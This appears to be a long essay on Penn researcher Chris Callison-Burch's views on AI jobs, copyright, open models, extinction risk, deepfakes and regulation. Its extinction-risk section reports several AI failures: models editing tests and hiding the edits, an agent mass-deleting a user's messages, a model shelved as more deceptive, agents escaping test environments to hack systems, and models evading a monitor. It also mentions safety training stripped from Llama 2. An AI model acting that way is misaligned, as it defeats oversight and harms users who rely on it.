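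Two of Callison-Burch's Penn colleagues, Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu, have modeled what happens when displaced workers look for other jobs. According to Penn Today, they divide the economy into intelligence tasks, which AI can take over, and physical tasks. In their model, rapid automation raises wages at first because the economy produces more. Then people leave intelligence jobs for physical ones, and their numbers may push wages down, which Marinescu compares to adding drivers without adding cars. Wages hold up better if growth in one kind of work raises demand for the other. Kording expects AI to make some people jobless, but somewhat slowly. His disagreement with Callison-Burch is thus mainly about speed, which matters because people need time to retrain.

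Callison-Burch advises worried workers to experiment with the tools, which makes sense for any one person. If demand supports 65 of the 100 jobs, someone who has mastered the tools is more likely to keep one. But if all 100 workers follow the advice, 35 still lose their jobs, and perhaps more, because the practice makes everyone more productive. The advice adds jobs only where people use the tools to make things that customers did not buy before. He seems to have had this kind of work in mind when he told Pappas in April 2024 that he could see his students founding a thousand startups.

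Universities have mostly taken the same approach. Penn Engineering's *Software Development in the Era of AI Coding Agents* (2025) proposes a second-year course on delegating coding to AI, and Drexel News' *To Prevent AI From Taking Graduates' Jobs, Comp-Sci Professors Try...More AI* (2026) describes similar efforts elsewhere. His testimony to Congress had addressed a shortage of jobs more directly. He said Congress's role could be as simple as retraining people or as complex as "creating a new WPA", a reference to the Works Progress Administration, which gave millions of unemployed Americans public jobs in the 1930s. Retraining, like experimenting, does little to help if there are too few jobs, whereas a public jobs program would create more of them.

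### What the artists are owed

At the February 2023 panel where he talked about racist computer programs, Callison-Burch said that the question of what developers owe the people whose data they use for training had also begun to change his thinking. Getty Images and a group of artists had recently sued companies that make image generators. Kording said that one artist's pictures make almost no difference to a model, but that perhaps a million people had made a decent living from such work, and together their creations were now making computer scientists rich. Popp reports that no one on the panel called that a fair deal or expected the lawsuits to succeed.

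Three months later Callison-Burch told Congress that training "squarely falls within fair use", the doctrine in US law that allows some copying without permission. In the written version he was more careful, saying that he was not a lawyer but found the argument compelling. He relied on the Google Books case, in which a court let Google scan copyrighted books to build a searchable index, partly because the index did not replace the books. He argued that training likewise copies works to learn facts and general patterns, which copyright does not protect. He added that without copyrighted material, developers would be left with sources such as Wikipedia, which makes up less than 1% of the training text, and books from 1927 or earlier. If every work needed a license, he thought, a few large corporations could go on building models but startups probably could not.

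The comparison with Google Books is weakest on whether AI replaces human work, because a search index does not produce new works. Ashley Irwin, then president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, told the same hearing that machine-made works would dilute the market for human ones. The photographer Jeffrey Sedlik said that stock photo agencies already sold AI companies licenses to train on pictures, so the choice was not simply between free use and the 1%. Sedlik also objected that courts must decide fair use case by case. In a letter to the subcommittee, Baumgarten (2023), a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, similarly criticized the "blanket assertion" of Sy Damle, another former general counsel, with whom Callison-Burch had agreed. By contrast, *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a 2025 law review article, argues that training serves a new purpose, the development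 of AI itself, and that courts should judge a model's outputs separately.

Callison-Burch makes the same distinction between training and output. In October 2021 he gave an early GPT model the first ten words of a Harry Potter novel and it reproduced several pages. He and colleagues, mostly at Google, had found that models copy much less if developers first remove repeated passages from the training text. He told Congress that such copying was rare and needed no new law. He may be right about copying, but that doesn't answer Irwin, since composers can still lose commissions to a model that never copies anyone's music.

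"I agree with the artists' objections," Callison-Burch wrote about models that reproduce a person's style, appearance or voice. He urged Congress to consider a law against exploiting people's likenesses for profit.

Irwin wanted consent, credit and compensation for creators. Callison-Burch proposed letting creators opt out of training, which gives them some say over consent but no credit or compensation. It also puts the work on the artist and comes too late for models already trained. In his research statement of November 2023, Callison-Burch described his talk to Irwin's society as part of an attempt to build bridges to people who worry about AI misappropriating their work. The songwriter Dan Navarro disputed even the vocabulary at the hearing, saying "My music isn't data," as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Artists Tell House IP Subcommittee in AI Hearing* (2023).

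Representative Zoe Lofgren asked whether the parties could reach a deal on compensation like the one Congress had made on royalties for streamed music. Callison-Burch replied that this would be harder to put into practice because a model can distill many works into something essentially original (Communications Daily, *OpenAI CEO Briefs House Judiciary on Automated Copyright Issues*, 2023). He was right that tracing an output to its sources is hard. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where he had spent part of his sabbatical, released OlmoTrace, a tool that finds training documents containing the same text as a model's answer (Ai2, 2025). But matching text does not prove that a document influenced the answer, and a melody or a style may leave no matching text.

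A payment scheme could instead pay for inclusion in the training text, without tracing outputs. Suppose AI companies put $1 billion a year (an invented figure) into a fund and divided it by length over a trillion words. Each word would earn a tenth of a cent, so a 100,000-word novel would earn $100 a year and a 200-word lyric 20 cents. The difficulty would be finding the owners and persuading them that such small payments were worth claiming.

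In the same research statement, Callison-Burch wrote that lawyers from companies including Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had approached him about serving as an expert witness. He did not say whether he had agreed. He had already taken his position in public by May 2023, but the companies that wanted his testimony share it, and two of them, Meta and Microsoft, have funded his research.

As of late 2026 the courts have not settled the question. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges found for Anthropic and Meta in June 2025, though one added that copying works to train models will often be illegal. It also reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but distinguished that tool from generative AI. Suits by authors and news publishers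 against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. The word "squarely" was therefore too strong. Lee (2025), a law professor who favors fair use, told a Senate subcommittee that even federal judges disagreed sharply. Callison-Burch had mentioned in his testimony that some training sets contained books gathered without their authors' consent, but he had not treated the way a company gets its copies as a separate legal problem, though it later led Anthropic to settle claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

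### Who can afford to build a model

Callison-Burch defended fair use partly because he opposed the concentration of power, and licensing costs favor rich companies, as do training costs. In 2023 Daphne Ippolito, a former doctoral student of his who was then at Google, told Popp that training the largest models cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and that developers usually have to train several versions to get a good one. Callison-Burch worried that this would leave power with the "small handful" of companies that could pay.

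In February 2023 he went to Arlington, Virginia, to lobby for a "national inference engine", a shared facility that government, universities, companies and non-profits would run with $200 million a year in federal money. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) He also wrote a position paper for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calling for national investment in language models. He argued that leaving them to a few companies could lead to serious economic and social inequality. He said it would also reduce academics to writing prompts and fine-tuning models through company interfaces, which "is not science".

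That is a little harsh. Outside tests of commercial systems can be good science, and his own group has since published some. But he had a point, because researchers who can reach a model only through its owner's interface usually cannot examine its parameters or learn what text it was trained on. If the owner changes or withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the experiment.

By April 2024 he had a cheaper answer, telling Pappas that academics could adapt models such as Meta's Llama to their own purposes, as hospitals and government agencies might. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. He also worried about misuse, because a developer cannot easily recall a model once people have copies. Researchers can examine the inside of an open-weight model and keep using it even if its developer withdraws it. But open weights do not reveal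 the training text, and universities still depend on a company being willing to give away an expensive product.

His group has worked on narrowing the gap. With Ai2, it developed CoSyn, which creates artificial examples for training open models to read charts, diagrams and labels (Scheffler, 2025, *AI Vision, Reinvented*). Scheffler writes that the researchers also hoped to avoid the legal and ethical problems of collecting copyrighted material from the web. CoSyn avoids these problems only in part if the language model that makes the examples was trained on such material.

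Some public money has followed, though much less than he asked for. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chipmaker Nvidia jointly awarded $152 million for an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. Peddie reports in *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* that the project runs for five years and will release its training data as well as its weights. The award comes to about $30 million a year, or 15% of what Callison-Burch had proposed, and part of it comes from Nvidia. In 2026 NSF and DARPA announced a program to give university-led projects access to computing and models on the scale that the leading companies have. Its partnership of government, universities and industry resembles his plan, but the research has to serve national security.

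Even without a national facility, open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Universities can therefore download and study far better models than those Callison-Burch was lobbying for access to in 2023. They still could not build one themselves, and the companies that can, including Moonshot and Amazon, could stop releasing their weights.

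## Machine intelligence, extinction, misinformation and regulation

In a June 2024 interview with Philadelphia Magazine, Callison-Burch said he was "confident that we've moved past the Turing Test", the best-known test of machine intelligence. He dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, listed deepfakes and misinformation among its harms, and called regulation "incredibly important". He answered briefly and gave few reasons.

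### The Turing test and what came after it

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 because he found the question of whether machines can think too vague to answer. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart after five minutes of questioning.

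Callison-Burch had only partial evidence for his claim when he made it. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego released in May 2024, people chatted with one partner for five minutes and then guessed whether it was a human or an AI. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. Jones and Bergen published the proper three-way test a year later, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators who talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 side by side picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

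So he was right, if slightly early. But GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who used internet slang. Without that instruction, interrogators chose it as the human 36% of the time, so the test partly measures how people expect a stranger to chat.

Callison-Burch didn't think passing it settled much. He said that computers had beaten the best human chess players when he was in college, and that being better than people at one task doesn't give a machine every attribute of human intelligence. He suggested reasoning about the world, planning and decision-making as the next frontier, and liked a friend's idea of testing machines on moral reasoning.

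Models have since gone well past the reasoning part of that frontier, at least in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A LessWrong analysis by djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematics is a favorable case because a program can check every step of a proof, which it can't do for a plan for a hospital's budget or a child's schooling.

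That unevenness supports Callison-Burch's caution about the word "intelligence". The physicist Max Tegmark told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that nobody yet has artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human. Tegmark and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 was 27% of the way there. Their 2025 paper put GPT-5 at a little under 60%, with a score of zero for storing new long-term memories.

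At the March 2026 Asimov debate, the Columbia statistician Cynthia Rush found it hard to see a danger in what is "still math at the bottom". One panelist replied that predicting the next word need not limit what a model can do, using the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars each night. The panelist argued that a model that could predict the next entry in Brahe's journal without seeing the sky would have to work out the laws of planetary motion, which Kepler discovered and Brahe never did. The transcript in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026) attributes this reply to Callison-Burch, but the speaker was probably Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because the reply continues his side of the argument and the transcript has other speaker errors. Callison-Burch's own remarks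 that evening were more modest. He said models pick up facts, "rudimentary common-sense reasoning" and even some physics from text, and that tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code could now be competent research assistants.

### A "vanishingly small" P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Callison-Burch told Philadelphia Magazine that his was "vanishingly small", without giving a number. He also rejected a letter by "some thoughtful academics" who, he said, wanted people to treat AI as an extinction-level event "equal to pandemics and climate change".

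He almost certainly meant the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023, but its wording is different. Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that the signatories wanted the world to make reducing this risk "a global priority", as it should with nuclear war and pandemics. They didn't mention climate change or claim that the risks were equally likely.

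The difference matters because a small probability can still justify a high priority. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000. Someone who put the chance at 1% could sign the statement while thinking that extinction will almost certainly not happen, whereas someone who put it at one in a million could reasonably refuse. Callison-Burch gave no reason for his estimate, but if it is as small as "vanishingly" suggests, he had grounds to reject the real statement as well as his version of it.

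Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, has probably made the best case for a low estimate of extinction risk. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he argues that extinction would be very hard to cause even on purpose, because people are numerous, scattered and adaptable. A plague that killed 99.99% of them would leave 800,000 alive, and an AI would still have to find them. Vermeer and his colleagues also considered nuclear war and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but thought that causing it would take a capable system a long and conspicuous effort.

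Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued at the debate that today's systems do not choose their own objectives and that the frightening scenarios depend on discoveries nobody has made. But he thought that systems able to improve themselves would need serious regulation.

Callison-Burch took a similar view. He called a killer "terminator" "speculative fiction" and considered job loss a much more significant problem. But he also called alignment, the problem of making AI systems helpful and safe, "a key challenge", and compared it to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He said the work of Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who wrote a document meant to govern the behavior of its model Claude, "gives me hope for the future". Soares compared such efforts to a nuclear power plant where one team is trying to find out what is happening inside and another is measuring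 whether it is exploding.

Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds nearly the opposite view. Developers train a model rather than writing its behavior line by line, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model rewarded for passing software tests may therefore learn to edit the tests, and may hide the edits better after a user complains. This is a nuisance in a weak system. But Soares argues that a system better than the best humans at every mental task could invent its own technology and pursue some equally unintended aim on a huge scale, and people would die as a side effect.

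Schmidt objected that this involves "an enormous number of assumptions", which is true of the last steps. Vermeer's argument also has a gap, because its estimate of how difficult extinction would be is based on methods people already know. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is a fair way to judge a system that would be better than people at inventing methods.

There is now better evidence on the early steps, and much of it favors Soares. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on a user's computer, when it suddenly began mass-deleting Yue's messages (Krebs on Security, 2026). In September, OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized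 tasks. Reuters also reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute had told the models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (isolated test environments), so this measures ability, not inclination.

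At the debate, Schmidt said that a model will follow all the steps if the user tells it to, and Soares answered, "Sometimes." These cases suggest that Soares was closer to the truth. But none of them involved an aim to harm people, and the systems were far from able to resist everyone trying to turn them off.

Informed people's estimates of the extinction risk from AI differ enormously. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) criticized the warning for not explaining what anyone should do about it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Franzen is more worried about people using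 AI to oppress and kill other people. In CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon professor who specializes in AI security called the risk real but the dire warnings misplaced.

Penn forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock estimated the risk of a disaster short of extinction by 2030, which Sun (2026) reported in *AI has a 0.48% chance of killing a tenth of humanity*. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so even this risk amounts to nearly four million expected deaths. A month earlier, the Daily Pennsylvanian's *No — AI will not wipe out humanity by 2030* (2026) reported that Penn experts rejected extinction by that date. The headline names no one, so it is not evidence of what Callison-Burch thinks. It is also a much weaker claim than his, since someone with a P(doom) of 10% for the century could agree with it.

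### Twenty months ahead

When Philadelphia Magazine asked about the world in 20 years, Callison-Burch said he could "hardly forecast 20 months into the future". This fits badly with a vanishingly small P(doom). Let $R$ be rapid growth in AI's abilities and $D$ a catastrophe. Then

$$P(D)=P(R)\,P(D\mid R)+P(\text{not }R)\,P(D\mid\text{not }R)\;\ge\;P(R)\,P(D\mid R)$$

If rapid growth has a 50% chance of happening and would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe (both numbers are invented), the total risk is at least 1%, however safe slow growth is. For him to get a total below one in 10,000 with the same 50% chance, the risk under rapid growth would have to be below one in 5,000.

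The two statements are consistent. A person can have no idea how fast cars will be in 2050 and still be sure that none will drive to the Moon. But Callison-Burch had just said he did not know how fast progress would be, so his confidence has to come from an argument that holds at any speed, like Vermeer's.

He said he couldn't tell whether growth was linear or exponential. Two months before that interview appeared, he had told Pappas that the field was "seemingly on an exponential growth curve". METR, a research non-profit, has since estimated the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 update, it estimated a doubling time of just over four months for the period since 2023.

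Take a model that can manage a one-hour task. If the length grows by an hour every seven months, the model's successors will manage tasks of almost four hours after 20 months. If it doubles every seven months, they will manage about seven hours, and if it doubles every four months, 32 hours. Over 20 years the linear path leads to tasks of 35 hours, and doubling every seven months leads to tasks of more than two million years. Nobody should believe the last figure. The trend will bend, or the measure will stop meaning anything, and no one knows when, so he was sensible to decline a 20-year forecast. (METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and a model that fails half the time is not one to leave alone with them.)

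His 20 months ended in February 2026. By then METR's estimates for the best models had risen from well under an hour to several hours. That month Vox's *AI agents could change your life* (2026) quoted him on agents that build software and operate a user's computer. He called it "an incredibly exciting time to use computers", then added, "Be cautious, be cautious, be cautious." Professional AI forecasters had trouble too. In January Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting very fast progress, had pushed back his timeline, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). The wave of mathematical proofs came later that year.

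### The fake Biden call and the open models

As an example of harm that had already happened, Callison-Burch pointed to a fake phone call that voters received just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. A voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The recording opened with one of Biden's favorite expressions, "What a bunch of malarkey", as quoted in Campaign Legal Center's *Democracy Decoded*.

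In February the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need the recipient's consent. In September it fined Steve Kramer, the political operative behind the scheme, $6 million, according to AARP. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025. The FCC could act within weeks because the 1991 law already covered robocalls, but it has no similar power over fake videos on social media.

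Deepfakes seem to have mattered less in 2024 than many people feared. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found no intent to deceive in half of the cases and concluded that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem. *Don't Panic Yet*, a study of the 2023–2024 elections around the world, found that other factors, including politicians' own willingness to lie, largely overshadowed AI's influence. Siwei Lyu, who studies faked media at the University at Buffalo, said in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that people who wanted to mislead voters had other ways to do it. Callison-Burch was right that the threat existed, but the robocall was not typical of what followed.

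Conversation with chatbots may be a more serious concern than forgery. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans chat with a model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The model backing Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about ten points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, which many voters would not bother to do, but a campaign can't easily buy an effect this large elsewhere.

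Hackenburg and colleagues also found that extra training could make a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. This finding bears on a worry Callison-Burch described to Pappas in 2024, that once a model is out, it is "hard to limit" the harmful uses people then find for it. He wanted regulation and mandated updates, because a widely available model could otherwise spread misinformation, hate speech and dangerous suggestions.

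Mandated updates work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can change it for everyone overnight. They are much less effective for an open-weight model, since people can keep the old version and even remove its safeguards. In 2023, researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200, in a project they called BadLlama. Developers can reliably limit such a model only before releasing it, which supports the testing rules Callison-Burch favors but is also a drawback of the openness he wants for universities.

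### Rules before release

His main argument for regulating AI is what happened with social media. He told Pappas that a platform for sharing photos with friends had turned into a place for misinformation and detachment, and that the government had failed to regulate it. "AI is like that and bigger," he said. In June 2024 he thought lawmakers regretted being slow to act on social media, Uber and Lyft, and he saw what seemed to be a bipartisan consensus for national legislation. He wanted rules that prevent harm and make companies follow best practices when they release a system, without stifling growth or competition, but he didn't say what those best practices should be.

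He again used Tay as a cautionary tale, to show how "negative societal biases get coded into" systems. Tay is a poor example of this, because it picked up its abuse from users, in what Microsoft called a coordinated attack. Checking its training data for bias would not have stopped the attack, but having people try to abuse it before the launch might have. Microsoft could at least switch Tay off, since it ran on the company's own machines.

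Schmidt argued at the debate that companies can't test for everything before release, because new abilities emerge unexpectedly in large models, so they have to fix problems as they appear. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that other products come with warranties and compliance statements, and that unpaid undergraduates kept finding faults that companies could have found themselves. Sweeney's point seems stronger for known harms, such as breaking fair housing or credit laws, because a company knows in advance what to test. Schmidt's is stronger for abilities nobody has seen before, where release in stages and the power to withdraw a model matter more than a checklist.

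The European Union has come closer to what Callison-Burch asked for. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test the models against misuse and report serious incidents. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI over the agents that had escaped. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

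The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on advanced models, so the consensus he saw in 2024 has not produced the legislation he expected. The government nevertheless has more power over AI than Tegmark suggests when he calls it the only US industry "less regulated than sandwiches". An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Companies can hardly follow best practices under it, because the administration has refused to release information on how the framework works.

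Members of Congress have proposed three major AI bills, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up evaluations and let a regulator block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's would also require approval before an advanced model is released. None has passed. A regulator in Washington or Brussels could stop a company from offering a dangerous open-weight model, but if it acted a week after the release, it could do little about the copies already made.
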